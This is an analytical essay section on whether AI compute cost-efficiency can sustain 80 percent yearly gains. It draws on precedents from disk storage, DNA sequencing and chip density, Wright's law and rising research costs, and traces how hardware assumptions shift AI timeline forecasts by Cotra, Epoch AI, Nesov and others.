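Hard disks never improved by 80 percent a year for long enough to serve as a precedent, but they show how a reliable trend can end. Disk makers judged progress by areal density, the amount of data stored per unit of disk surface. Its growth is often called Kryder's law, after Mark Kryder, a former research chief at the disk maker Seagate. The National Academies' *Current Data Storage Technologies* (2024), part of a report to US intelligence agencies on long-term archives, gives the growth rates before and after the trend broke.

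| Measure | Period | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data per unit of disk area | 2000s | 39% | 2.1 years |
| Data per unit of disk area | 2009–2018 | 7.6% | 9.5 years |
| Storage per dollar | 2000s | 43% | 1.9 years |
| Storage per dollar | recent years | 11% | 6.6 years |
| Storage per dollar | expected over the next decade | 7–15% | 5–10 years |

The cause is partly physical. A disk records each bit in a patch of tiny magnetic grains, and it needs enough grains in the patch to give a clean signal, so smaller bits require smaller grains. Heat constantly disturbs the grains, and a grain that is too small eventually flips by itself and loses its data. The average time before it flips is roughly

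t = t₀ × e^(K × V / (k × T))

where V is the grain's volume, K is a property of the material that measures how firmly it holds its magnetisation, t₀ is about a billionth of a second, and k and T are Boltzmann's constant and the temperature, as in Landauer's formula. If the exponent is 60, a grain keeps its state for billions of years. Halving the grain's volume halves the exponent to 30, and the grain then flips after about three hours.

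Engineers can restore the exponent by choosing a material with a higher K. But such a material needs a stronger magnetic field to write on it, and the metal in the write head limits how strong a field it can produce. Disk makers therefore could not keep shrinking the grains without making them either unable to hold data or impossible to write. They added more platters to each drive instead, but each extra platter costs money, so this lowers the price of storage less than higher density did.

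Forecasts that extended the old rate failed badly. Growth of 39 percent a year from 2009 would have raised density 19-fold by 2018, but the actual rate raised it only 1.9-fold. Budgets that relied on the trend would also have failed. If an archive's data grew 43 percent a year and its managers expected storage per dollar to keep pace, they would have planned for a level yearly bill. If storage per dollar improved only 11 percent a year, the bill after nine years would be almost ten times what they had planned.

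David Rosenthal, a specialist in digital preservation, published a post in 2011 that was sceptical of both Moore's and Kryder's laws. He returned to the subject in *The Kelvin Limit* (DSHR's Blog, 2026), where a reader noted in a comment that Kryder's law has since broken.

The industry's answer is heat-assisted recording, in which a laser briefly heats a spot of hard-to-write material so that an ordinary head can magnetise it. The National Academies report an industry consensus that drives can reach about 100 terabytes this way, compared with a little over 20 when the report appeared. They still advise against counting on price falls like those of the past, and think a two- to fourfold reduction over ten years is more reasonable. Matt Klusas of West Ox Advisors says, in the same comment on Rosenthal's blog, that the new drives use 45 to 60 percent more power per terabyte than the best conventional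 ones.

Lauhoff and Shahidi (2025), of IBM, told a Library of Congress meeting that flash memory and magnetic tape were still improving at their historical rates while disks had slowed. Tape has more room to improve because it stores about a hundredth as much data per unit of area as a disk, so its grains are further from the limit. However, IBM sells tape systems, and tape products have improved more slowly than the laboratory trend. Cartridge capacity used to double with each generation, every three to four years, which is 19 to 26 percent a year. The generation released in 2020 held only 50 percent more than that of 2017, a gain of 14 percent a year.

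Flash has replaced disks in most personal computers because it is faster and uses less power. But it still costs several times as much per terabyte, so it did not keep storage prices falling fast in the way that second-generation machines did for sequencing prices. Disks still hold more than 80 percent of the data in data centres.

### How far the precedent carries

An average of 80 percent a year over two decades is possible, since sequencing achieved it and, on Nordhaus's 2007 figures, so did complete computers between 1985 and 2006. Sequencing reached that average only by replacing its method, so a forecaster who cites it to support 80 percent for compute is predicting a replacement that brings a similar gain. If AI chips kept improving by 40 percent a year, averaging 80 percent over twenty years would take a further 150-fold gain from some new way of computing, or 44-fold if they improved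 by 49 percent a year. Sequencing had only one jump of that size in 21 years, and there was no sign of it in the trend before 2008. By October 2011, a genome cost 168 times less than it would have on the old trend.

Even celebrated technologies usually improve more slowly. By Epoch AI's figures, lithium-ion battery capacity per dollar grew 16 percent a year from 1991 to 2024 (doubling every 4.7 years), and American household electricity per dollar grew 5 percent a year from 1892 to 1973 (doubling every 14 years).

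Batteries and electricity are also famous successes, so even this sample is biased toward technologies whose costs fell. People compile cost records for technologies that became important, often because they became cheap, and tend to forget the ones that stayed expensive. Our World in Data's *costs of 66 different technologies over time* (2025) uses a broader collection by the researchers Doyne Farmer and François Lafond, which includes both DNA sequencing and nuclear power, whose construction costs rose in the United States.

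Choosing a precedent because its costs collapsed can make such collapses seem more likely than they are. Suppose each of 66 technologies has an independent 2 percent chance of a collapse in cost like the one in sequencing. The chance that at least one of them has such a collapse is 1 − 0.98^66, or about 74 percent. Someone who looks through the list afterwards will probably find a spectacular case, even though any technology named in advance had only a 2 percent chance.

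Computing improved by about 50 percent a year from 1940 to 2001, which puts it among the fastest-improving technologies. Its engineers have also replaced the underlying technology several times, from vacuum tubes to transistors to microprocessors. The 50 percent rate includes the gains from those replacements, so a forecaster who expects another replacement to raise that rate has to explain why it would bring a larger gain than the earlier ones.

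## Why rates this high are hard to sustain

Growth of 80 percent a year has happened several times, sometimes for more than a decade. The table's fourth column gives the longest period over which each record averaged about 80 percent a year or more.

| Quantity | Years | Growth per year (doubling time) | Longest stretch at about 80% or more | What slowed it, or is likely to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
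| Components per chip | 1959–1975, then to 2021 | 100% (1 year), then 41% (2.0 years) | 16 years | Chips had little wasted space left to fill |
| Computations per unit of energy, all computers | 1946–2009 | 56% (1.57 years) | None | Voltage stopped falling |
| The same, Nvidia AI chips | 2012–2024 | 81% (1.17 years) | 12 years | Numbers are already down to 4 bits |
| Computing per dollar, complete computers | 1940–2001 | 51% (1.7 years) | 21 years, 1985–2006 | Clock speeds stalled |
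| Performance per dollar, AI chips | 2023–2025 | 49% (1.7 years) | 1 year, 2025 | Most gains arrive with a new chip generation |
| Performance per dollar, AI supercomputers | 2019–2025 | 32% (2.5 years) | None | Better chips cost more |
| AI answers of fixed quality per dollar | 2023–2026 | 1,200% (3 months) | All 3 years | The largest savings come early |
| DNA sequencing per dollar | 2001–2022 | 80% (1.18 years) | All 21 years, because of four | The new method matured |
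| Disk storage per dollar | 2000s, then recent years | 43% (1.9 years), then 11% (6.6 years) | None | Magnetic grains became too small to hold data |

In each of the four stretches longer than a decade, engineers were using up something limited: empty space on the chip, room to raise the clock speed, surplus bits in each number, or the waste in an old way of reading DNA.

Picking the fastest period from each record in hindsight also makes growth of 80 percent a year look more common than it was. Nordhaus's estimates by decade are a fairer sample because the decades start at fixed dates. Computing per dollar grew by at least 80 percent a year in one of six decades in the 2002 estimates and in two of six in the 2007 version.

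### Some gains come only once

A chipmaker can cut numbers from 32 bits to 4, give up part of its profit margin or add circuits for matrix arithmetic, but it cannot keep repeating any of these changes indefinitely. The usual reply is that new one-time gains keep arriving, and the recent history of AI chips supports this. On Dally's figures, shorter numbers and sparsity together made Nvidia's chips 32 times as fast in ten years, or one extra doubling every two years. If everything else improved by 40 percent a year, reaching 80 percent would require only one extra doubling from these one-time gains every 2.8 years.

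The one-time gains in that decade were large enough, but they raised speed, not speed per dollar. If prices rose 23 percent a year, as they did for Nvidia's fastest GPUs, then with the decade's 1,000-fold gain in speed, speed per dollar would have grown about 63 percent a year, doubling every 1.4 years. That is less than 80 percent, even in a decade unusually rich in one-time gains.

*Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* sorts the possible gains into four groups and treats total efficiency as their product:

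efficiency ≈ silicon × number formats × architecture × systems

Architecture covers changes such as sparsity, which cut the physical work needed for a given result. Systems covers software, communication between chips and how busy the machines are. The paper argues that transistors no longer supply all of each doubling, so the other groups must supply more of it. If silicon now gives 10 percent a year, as smaller transistors did in Dally's breakdown, the other three must together give 64 percent a year to reach 80 percent, or about 18 percent each. The argument shows that AI developers need these gains to keep scaling up cheaply, but it is not evidence that they will get them.

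A list of known one-time gains tends to be too short. A forecaster in October 2007 who listed the remaining ways to improve Sanger sequencing would have missed the machines that replaced it. The future supply of such gains could therefore be larger or smaller than expected, and a forecast of 80 percent a year is correct only if the supply stays high for the whole period.

### Each doubling takes more research

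Companies have kept Moore's law going by hiring more people to work on it. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) found in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* that doubling chip density took more than 18 times as many researchers in the mid-2010s as in the early 1970s. Density doubled about 21 times in between, so each doubling took, on average, roughly 15 percent more researchers than the one before.

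A simple equation reproduces that pattern:

yearly growth = k × research effort / efficiency^0.2

Here k is a constant, and the exponent is 0.2 because 2^0.2 is about 1.15. If cost-efficiency follows the same rule, the equation shows how much research a given rate requires.

| Growth per year | Research effort needed at the start | Yearly rise in effort | Effort needed after 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
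| 41% (doubling every 2 years) | 1 | 7% | 4 |
| 80% (doubling every 1.18 years) | 1.7 | 13% | 18 |

If research effort stopped growing, progress would slow but not stop. Cost-efficiency gains that started at 80 percent a year would fall to 31 percent after ten years and 19 percent after twenty. Research effort could stop growing if AI companies stopped raising their spending on chips, since chip sales pay for most chip research.

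Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a comment on an early version of the study, objects to calling this a decline in research productivity. Chips had become about 32 million times as dense since the early 1970s, and the next doubling would add as much density as all the earlier ones together. The comment therefore finds it unsurprising that this step takes, by its figure, 25 times as many researchers, and sees no good reason ever to have expected constant exponential growth. The objection is reasonable, but it does not support a forecast of 80 percent a year, because keeping up a constant rate still takes more research every year, whether ideas are "harder to find" or the steps are bigger.

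A better reply is that AI could do the research. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year. If AI systems could replace chip researchers, an 18-fold rise in research effort over twenty years would be easy to supply.

So far, AI has given chip designers and programmers useful but small improvements. Google DeepMind reported in 2025 that AlphaEvolve, an AI system that writes and tests programs, had simplified an arithmetic circuit for an upcoming TPU. AlphaEvolve also sped up an important part of the code that trains Gemini models by 23 percent, which cut total training time by only 1 percent. The savings that OpenAI credited to GPT-5.6 Sol in 2026 came from better serving software, not better chips.

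AI systems also can't yet do all of a researcher's job. In November 2026, Epoch AI tested six models on tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee. That may change within a few years. But chip research also involves building trial circuits in a factory and measuring how many of them work, and a faster designer still has to wait for wafers. AI is most likely to speed up software, circuit design and layout, and least likely to speed up the manufacturing steps that determine what a transistor costs.

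### The slowest part comes to dominate the cost

Networks, buildings and power supplies improve more slowly than chips, which limits the whole system's gains, but engineers can redesign them too. Running AI agents, which work through a task in many steps, is a good example of how much such redesign helps.

At each step, an agent's model needs the whole conversation so far. Suppose a task takes 50 steps and each adds 2,000 tokens. A system that reprocesses the conversation at every step handles 2.55 million tokens in total. A system that saves the intermediate results from earlier steps, called the KV cache, processes only the 100,000 new tokens. If processing input took 90 percent of the original time and generating output took 10 percent, caching makes the whole job 7.4 times as fast on the same chips.

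The next improvement is much harder to get. Reading now takes about a quarter of the time, so eliminating it completely would make the job only 1.35 times as fast. Saving the results also creates a new bottleneck. SemiAnalysis describes running agents as a systems problem because the saved results have to move between machines and long conversations strain the fast memory next to each GPU. Operators then have to move some of the data to slower memory or disks. Memory bandwidth per dollar grew only 6 percent a year on Nvidia's fastest GPUs, so this redesign shifts work to one of the slowest-improving parts.

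Some parts of a data centre also take years to redesign. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt-scale site takes about 2.1 years to build, and the owner then uses the buildings for much longer than the chips. Better cooling or power systems therefore mostly lower costs at new sites.

### Physical limits slow progress before anyone reaches them

Landauer's minimum is a distant physical limit, but the practical limits are closer. Ho and colleagues' central estimate of a 200-fold improvement on the H100 leaves room for only about nine years of growth at 80 percent a year.

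Growth usually slows before it reaches a ceiling. Suppose the growth rate falls in proportion to the share of the ceiling already reached. An industry that starts out growing 80 percent a year, with a ceiling 200 times its starting level, would then slow as follows.

| Years since the start | Efficiency, start = 1 | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 80% | 1.2 years |
| 5 | 17 | 71% | 1.3 years |
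| 9 | 100 | 34% | 2.4 years |
| 12 | 171 | 9% | 8.0 years |

For five years, an observer would see only a slight slowdown. Actual progress could slow earlier or later, but the example shows why several good years are weak evidence of how far away a limit is.

The ceiling applies only to the present kind of chip. Possible replacements such as quantum computing, carbon nanotubes and photonics (computing with light) may take a while to mature, according to the MIT CSAIL news article *if transistors can’t get smaller, then software developers have to get smarter*. Sustaining gains of 80 percent a year for twenty years would require one of them, or something unforeseen, to be cheap and widely available in roughly a decade.

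### Wright's law: progress through production

Costs also fall because companies learn from making things. Wright's law, which the aeronautical engineer Theodore Wright described for aircraft in 1936, holds that the cost of a unit falls by a fixed percentage each time total output doubles. Total output means everything the industry has ever made, not this year's production. The formula is

cost = first cost × (total output)^(−b)

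where 2^(−b) is the share of the cost that remains after a doubling. If cost falls 20 percent per doubling, 2^(−b) is 0.8 and b is 0.32. A product that costs $100 when the industry has made 1,000 units costs $80 at 2,000 units, $64 at 4,000 and $51 at 8,000.

An 80 percent yearly gain in computing per dollar means that the cost of computing falls to 56 percent of its previous level each year. If cost falls 20 percent with each doubling of total output (a learning rate of 20 percent), total output has to double 2.6 times a year, a 6.2-fold increase. The table gives the yearly gain in computing per dollar, with its doubling time, for other growth rates and learning rates.

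| Yearly growth in total output | 10% cheaper per doubling | 20% cheaper per doubling | 30% cheaper per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 15% (5.0 years) | 34% (2.3 years) | 60% (1.5 years) |
| 3.3-fold | 20% (3.8 years) | 47% (1.8 years) | 85% (1.1 years) |
| 6-fold | 31% (2.5 years) | 78% (1.2 years) | 151% (0.8 years) |

Output has recently grown at rates within this range. *Globalni kapacitet AI-ja udvostručuje se svakih sedam mjeseci*, an article in the Croatian technology magazine Mreža, reports that the total capacity of AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Epoch AI finds that growth in the computing power sold each quarter slowed from about 6-fold in 2023 to 2.5-fold a year since 2024. It also sees hints of a further slowdown, though these are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations.

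The 20 percent figure is an assumption, but Epoch AI's quarterly table of chip sales and prices allows a check for AI chips. Multiplying each year's spending by performance per dollar gives the computing power sold that year, and adding up the years gives total output since the start of 2023.

| Change | Performance per dollar | Total computing power sold since 2023 | Implied fall in cost per doubling |
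|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 to 2024 | 1.23 times | 4.8 times | 9% |
| 2024 to 2025 | 1.91 times | 3.5 times | 30% |
| 2023 to 2025 | 2.35 times | 17 times | 19% |

The two-year average supports the assumed 20 percent. Including the chips sold before 2023 would raise the average a little, because total output would then have grown less. But the two yearly figures differ widely, and the year with faster output growth had the smaller gain. Production alone therefore does not explain the yearly figures, which depend on when Nvidia releases a new generation. The prices also include Nvidia's profit, so part of what looks like learning is a change in markup.

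The law has a deeper problem as a forecasting tool because when output grows and cost falls at steady rates, it is impossible to tell from the data whether production lowered the cost or both changed with time. If research lowers costs regardless of sales, making more chips would not make costs fall faster.

If the law does hold, sustaining gains of 80 percent a year would require spending to grow about 3.45-fold a year. Output would have to grow 6.2-fold a year, while each dollar would buy 1.8 times as much computing power as the year before. According to Epoch AI's figures, buyers spent about $196 billion on AI chips in 2025, 63 percent more than in 2024. If spending grew 3.45-fold a year from there, it would reach $2.3 trillion in 2027 and $28 trillion in 2029, which is close to the yearly output of the American economy. If spending only doubled every year, cost-efficiency would improve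 by 39 percent a year, doubling every 2.1 years.

### How much software and chip design could still add

In *There's plenty of room at the Top*, Leiserson, Thompson and colleagues (2020) make the best case for large untapped gains. They argue that, as transistors stop shrinking, gains will have to come from the top of the computing stack, through better software, better algorithms and simpler, more specialised hardware.

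The article's main example is a program that multiplies two large tables of numbers, or matrices. Mytton reports in *Paper notes*, a summary of the article, that translating the four-line program from Python, a convenient but slow language, into C made it 47 times as fast. Adapting it to the processor as well made it 62,806 times as fast as the original on the same hardware.

An MIT lecture repeats the exercise step by step on matrices with 4,096 rows and columns, which take about 137 billion arithmetic operations to multiply.

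| Version of the program | Running time in seconds | Gain over the previous version |
|---|---|---|
| Python | 21,042 | |
| Java | 2,387 | 8.8 times |
| C | 1,156 | 2.1 times |
| Loops in a better order | 178 | 6.5 times |
| Compiler told to optimise | 55 | 3.3 times |
| Work shared among the cores | 3.0 | 18 times |
| Matrices split into smaller blocks | 1.3 | 2.3 times |
| Several numbers per instruction, chosen by the compiler | 0.70 | 1.9 times |
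| Several numbers per instruction, chosen by the programmer | 0.39 | 1.8 times |

Python handles each operation separately, with a lot of checking, while a C compiler translates the whole program into machine instructions before it runs. Changing the order of the loops doesn't change the arithmetic, but it lets the program read memory in sequence, which is much faster than jumping around. Splitting the matrices into blocks lets the processor keep the numbers it needs in its own small, fast memory.

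The total gain is about 53,000-fold, equal to 18 and a half years of growth at 80 percent a year. But the last version already runs at 42 percent of the processor's peak speed, so at most a factor of 2.4 remains, or another year and a half of growth at that rate. Intel's ready-made mathematics library does the same job in 0.41 seconds, so a programmer who calls it gets nearly all of the gain at once.

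AI developers already run their matrix arithmetic through highly tuned libraries, so they can't expect the 53,000-fold gain that an ordinary program might get. They have more to gain from reducing the time chips sit idle, moving data more efficiently and improving the design of their models. The rapid fall in AI prices that Gundlach and colleagues measured shows how quickly developers can use up such savings, though most of the fall did not come from cheaper computing.

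Leiserson and colleagues do not promise a new Moore's law either. In the abstract of *There's Plenty of Room at the Top*, they describe the coming gains as "opportunistic, uneven, and sporadic" and expect diminishing returns. Shrinking transistors improved almost every program with no effort from its author, whereas a software improvement helps only the programs that someone rewrites. They see the best prospects in big system components, where one organisation can pay for the work and keep the benefit. AI fits this description unusually well, because a few companies run the same models on enormous numbers of machines, and some of those companies also design the chips. Koomey also thinks gains at the top are available, but only with changes in technology, organisation and business models.

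Using a fixed reserve of possible gains faster raises the growth rate but shortens the time the reserve lasts. A 100-fold reserve could by itself support growth of 80 percent a year for 7.8 years, or 41 percent a year for 13.4 years.

The reserves already identified in AI computing give a rough idea of how long cost-efficiency could keep growing 80 percent a year. If the steady trend is the 32 percent a year of AI supercomputers, the reserves have to supply a further 36 percent a year, compounded. Shorter number formats, idle GPUs and Nvidia's margin are the three reserves large enough to matter.

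| Reserve | If fully used | Gain | If partly used | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter numbers | 4 bits to 1 | 4 times | 4 bits to 2 | 2 times |
| Busier GPUs | 35% of capacity to 100% | 2.9 times | 35% to 70% | 2 times |
| Lower Nvidia margin, effect on building cost | No gross profit | 1.4 times | Gross margin of 50% | 1.2 times |
| All three | | 16 times | | 4.9 times |
| Time they sustain 80% a year | | 9 years | | 5 years |

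The nine-year figure is close to the upper limit for these reserves. It requires 1-bit arithmetic without any loss of accuracy, GPUs that are never idle and a chipmaker that earns no margin to pay its engineers. The five-year figure is more plausible, although Mytton notes that even the best cloud data centres reach only about 50 percent utilisation. Once the reserves ran out, growth would fall back to 32 percent a year, a doubling every 2.5 years, unless engineers had found new ones.

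## What the assumption does to AI forecasts

Hardware progress enters an AI forecast through the price of computing. For a single training run,

training compute = spending × compute per dollar

with compute counted in FLOP. Forecasters then multiply by the gain from better algorithms since a chosen base year:

effective compute = training compute × algorithmic progress

Effective compute is the number of FLOP a developer would need to reach the same performance with the base year's algorithms. The terms multiply, so their yearly growth factors do too.

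Epoch AI reports that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown 5-fold a year since 2020, while the cost of training them has grown 3.5-fold a year. Compute per training dollar therefore grew about 43 percent a year, doubling every 1.9 years. That growth rate is close to the 49 percent a year measured for AI chips. On a logarithmic scale, higher spending accounted for 78 percent of the growth in training compute and cheaper computing for 22 percent.

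### The rates that forecasters chose

Cotra's 2020 model assumes that the price of compute halves every 2.5 years between 2025 and 2100, according to Hadshar in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*. That is a gain of 32 percent a year in compute per dollar. Prices fell more slowly between 2008 and 2018, but Cotra gave weight to the longer, faster trend before 2008. Cotra also called the hardware price estimates the "most likely to be knowably mistaken" and trusted them only until about 2040. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* objects that even 32 percent a year is too fast to last fifty years.

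An 80 percent rate would have changed Cotra's dates a great deal. If spending and compute per dollar both double every 2.5 years, training compute grows a millionfold in 25 years. If compute per dollar grows 80 percent a year instead, the same increase takes 16 years.

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament that asked similar questions. About thirty superforecasters, people with strong records in earlier contests, gave answers that imply compute prices halve every 4.1 years, or 18 percent more compute per dollar each year. Putting their answers into Cotra's model moved its median date for transformative AI from 2050 to about 2090. Hadshar attributes most of the shift to slower growth in spending and, to a lesser extent, slower falls in compute prices. The superforecasters' numbers deserve little weight, because one team noted that five of its eight members had used outdated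 prices. By 2023, compute per dollar had passed what they expected for 2024.

A wrong starting value can matter as much as a wrong rate. In a 2022 update, Cotra noted that the newest chip did two to three times as much computation per dollar as the one in the original model, that large companies paid a half to a third of the listed rental price, and that developers now used about half of a chip's peak speed instead of a third. These corrections raise the starting value 6- to 13-fold, which equals six to nine years of progress at Cotra's rate, or three to four and a half at 80 percent a year.

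Epoch AI's Direct Approach model of 2023 fixes the price of a top GPU at $5,000, so any gain in speed raises compute per dollar by the same proportion. This assumption is generous, since Nvidia's launch prices have kept rising. The model starts from the trend in GPU speed and adds a gain from specialising chips for AI, with a median of about 26 percent a year and a cap of 250-fold. If GPU speed grew 30 percent a year, Epoch AI's example of quick improvement, the combined rate would be 64 percent, a doubling every 1.4 years. The "80%" that recurs in Epoch AI's description refers to the width of its confidence intervals, not a growth rate.

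Faster progress also shortens the working life of GPUs in this model, because owners replace them sooner. Epoch AI sets that life at 1.2 / (r + 0.1) years, where r is the yearly growth in speed, which gives three years at 30 percent growth and 16 months at 80 percent. At first, a dollar therefore buys less than half as much lifetime compute at 80 percent as at 30 percent, and it takes two and a half years to catch up.

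*GATE* makes hardware efficiency depend on how much the simulated economy invests in hardware research, up to a limit that the user can set. It does not assume a fixed rate of improvement.

In the compute forecast for AI 2027, Dean expects the world's stock of AI computing power to grow 2.25-fold a year, the product of a 1.35-fold gain from chip efficiency and a 1.65-fold gain from chip production. Chip efficiency here means speed per unit of silicon area, not per dollar. Dean projected that Nvidia's Rubin GPU would be six times as fast as an H100 with 2.4 times the silicon, a 2.5-fold efficiency gain over three years. In Dean's separate estimate of total cost, compute per dollar also improves by 35 percent a year. Between 2023 and 2027, spending rises 9-fold and compute per dollar 3.3-fold, which gives the same 30-fold rise in yearly computing output that Dean gets from counting chips.

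If cost-efficiency improved 80 percent a year from 2023, the computing power Dean expects factories to make in 2027 would cost about $290 billion instead of $900 billion. That improvement would not by itself increase the amount made, because advanced packaging and memory limit how many chips the factories can produce.

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), a newer model from the AI 2027 team, puts the full automation of coding in 2032. The earlier version put it in 2027 or 2028, and the date moved mainly because the team changed how it models AI's contribution to AI research. In most of the new model's simulations, most of the progress comes from software.

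The error in Cotra's forecast was also in software. Astral Codex Ten found in 2026 that Cotra had been close on spending and on compute per dollar, but had assumed that algorithms would improve 30 percent a year when the actual figure was about 200 percent. That error alone made the forecast's yearly multiplier for effective compute too low by a factor of 2.3. Assuming that hardware improves 80 percent a year instead of 49 would make the multiplier too high by a factor of 1.2.

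| Forecast | What grows | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra, 2020 | Compute per dollar | 32% | 2.5 years |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Compute per dollar | 18% | 4.1 years |
| Epoch AI, Direct Approach, 2023 | Speed of a GPU at a fixed price | GPU trend plus about 26% | varies |
| *GATE*, 2025 | Hardware efficiency | depends on research spending | varies |
| Dean, 2025 | Speed per unit of silicon | 35% | 2.3 years |
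| Dean, 2025 | Compute per dollar of total cost | 35% | 2.3 years |

### When spending stops rising

Hardware matters most after companies can no longer raise their budgets. Nesov (2025), in *Slowdown After 2028*, works through what would happen then.

OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022 on about 24,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips. A site in Abilene, Texas, was due to have 400,000 to 500,000 Blackwell chips in 2026, with about 160 times the total speed of GPT-4's system. The speed of the largest training systems was therefore growing 3.55-fold a year. Most of that growth came from higher spending, since a leading system cost $4–5 billion in 2024 and the Abilene site would cost $22–28 billion. If spending kept growing at that pace, a system would cost $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030. Nesov doubts anyone would pay $770 billion unless AI had become far more valuable by then.

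Nesov estimates that a system, including networking and buildings as well as chips, cost about $45,000 for each 10^15 FLOP per second in 2024 and $22,000 in 2026. Compute per dollar therefore roughly doubled in two years, a gain of about 42 percent a year.

Between 2022 and 2028, the largest systems would grow about 2,000-fold. If spending then levelled off, they would grow only as fast as compute per dollar. Another 2,000-fold increase would take about 22 years, until 2050, if compute per dollar grew 1.4-fold a year, and 13 years, until 2041, if it grew 1.8-fold a year.

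Several readers questioned the rate of 1.4. One expected Nvidia's profit margin to shrink, which would lower the cost of data centres. Nesov replied that even removing 60 percent of a system's cost would shorten the 22 years by less than three. If the margin shrank before 2030, the later slowdown would also be sharper, because more of the growth would already have happened.

Another reader calculated the growth from chip production instead of budgets:

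training compute = speed per unit of silicon × silicon produced × share used in the run × training time

Until 2028 this gives about 3.4-fold a year, which matches Nesov's figure. After that, the reader expected production to grow 1.3-fold a year and speed per unit of silicon 1.2-fold, for a combined 1.56-fold. Nesov got almost the same number by assuming the largest companies' budgets grow about 10 percent a year, and moved the date for the second 2,000-fold increase from 2050 to 2045. The agreement is helpful but weak evidence, since both sets of growth rates are guesses about future decades.

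### If chip research depends on the same money

Benjamin Todd made the most important objection. If spending on chips stopped growing, Nvidia's research budget would stop growing too, and Todd thought hardware gains could then fall to nearly zero. The two terms in the identity would slow down together.

"Nearly zero" is probably too strong. Under the rule that each doubling of efficiency takes 15 percent more research effort than the last, a constant research budget gives

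efficiency after t years = (1 + 0.2 × g × t)^5

where g is the logarithm of the starting growth factor, such as ln 1.4 = 0.34. The table gives the time the second 2,000-fold increase would take if spending on training systems levelled off.

| Compute per dollar when spending levels off | Rate continues | Chip research stops growing |
|---|---|---|
| 40% a year (doubling every 2.1 years) | 22.6 years | 53 years |
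| 49% a year (1.7 years) | 19.1 years | 45 years |
| 80% a year (1.18 years) | 12.9 years | 30 years |

A forecaster who assumes gains of 80 percent a year but ignores the research budget could be wrong by more than the gap between 40 and 80 percent.

Nesov answered that chip research takes many years to produce results, so the spending of 2022 to 2030 could keep improving hardware well into the 2030s. Nesov also expected total spending on computing to keep rising as more businesses adopted AI, even if the largest training systems stopped growing. Both points are plausible, so the likely outcome is somewhere between the last two columns. Todd's objection is still a reason not to use 80 percent after spending plateaus, because sustaining that rate requires research effort to keep rising.

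### How large the error becomes

If a forecaster assumes gains of 80 percent a year and the true rate is lower, the forecast overstates the compute a dollar buys after n years by a factor of (1.8 / g)^n, where g is the true annual growth factor.

| True growth per year | After 3 years | After 5 years | After 10 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 49% (doubling every 1.7 years) | 1.8 times | 2.6 times | 6.6 times | 44 times |
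| 40% (2.1 years) | 2.1 times | 3.5 times | 12 times | 150 times |
| 32% (2.5 years) | 2.5 times | 4.7 times | 22 times | 490 times |

A company that budgets for a fixed amount of computing ten years from now, assuming cost-efficiency gains of 80 percent a year, would need 6.6 times that budget if the true rate were 49 percent.

How much the assumption shifts a forecast date depends on how much of the growth in effective compute comes from hardware. Suppose an AI system needs 1,000 times today's effective compute. The table compares how long developers would take to reach that level if compute per dollar grew 49 or 80 percent a year.

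| Other sources of growth | Hardware at 49% | Hardware at 80% | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending 3.5-fold, algorithms 3-fold a year | 2.5 years | 2.35 years | 2 months |
| Spending flat, algorithms 3-fold | 4.6 years | 4.1 years | 6 months |
| Spending flat, algorithms 1.3-fold | 10.4 years | 8.1 years | 2.3 years |
| Spending and algorithms both flat | 17.3 years | 11.8 years | 5.6 years |

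If AI budgets keep growing as fast as they have recently, the rate at which hardware becomes more cost-efficient will hardly matter for the next two or three years. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure rose from $433 million in 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. That growth far outweighs any plausible difference in chip prices. Construction time can also limit how fast companies turn cheaper chips into larger systems. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* projects that Meta's Hyperion data centre will take four to five years to build.

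The middle rows of the table may be too optimistic, because they treat algorithmic progress as independent of computing. Researchers need computing to test new algorithms. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, modelled this link for METR's time horizon, the length of software task that AI agents can complete with 50 percent reliability, measured by how long people take. The time horizon had doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. In their model, algorithms improve in proportion to the growth of the compute available for experiments, so that

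growth of time horizon = c × growth of total research compute

with both growth rates in logarithmic terms and c constant. Halving the growth of compute halves the growth of the time horizon.

They then used OpenAI's own spending projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028, and assumed compute per dollar would keep improving at its 2018–2025 rate. Under these assumptions, AI agents that succeed at month-long tasks 50 percent of the time arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. For an 80 percent success rate, the delay is seven years.

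The growth rate of compute per dollar enters this model twice, through larger training runs and through better algorithms. OpenAI's research compute and the time horizon had grown at nearly the same pace, so c is close to one. If spending went flat, the time horizon would double only as often as compute per dollar. Going from eight-hour tasks to tasks that take a 167-hour working month requires 4.4 doublings, or 2.6 years at the past pace. With flat spending, it would take 7.6 years if compute per dollar grew 49 percent a year, and 5.2 years if it grew 80 percent.

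The link between compute and algorithms is an assumption. Whitfill and colleagues checked one part of the model by comparing small and large versions of the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 models. The time horizon rose with training compute along a roughly straight line on logarithmic scales, though it levelled off somewhat for the largest models. But the model leaves out research labour, so it rules out the possibility that AI researchers find better algorithms without more computing. If that happened, algorithms could keep improving quickly after spending levelled off, and the hardware rate would matter much less.
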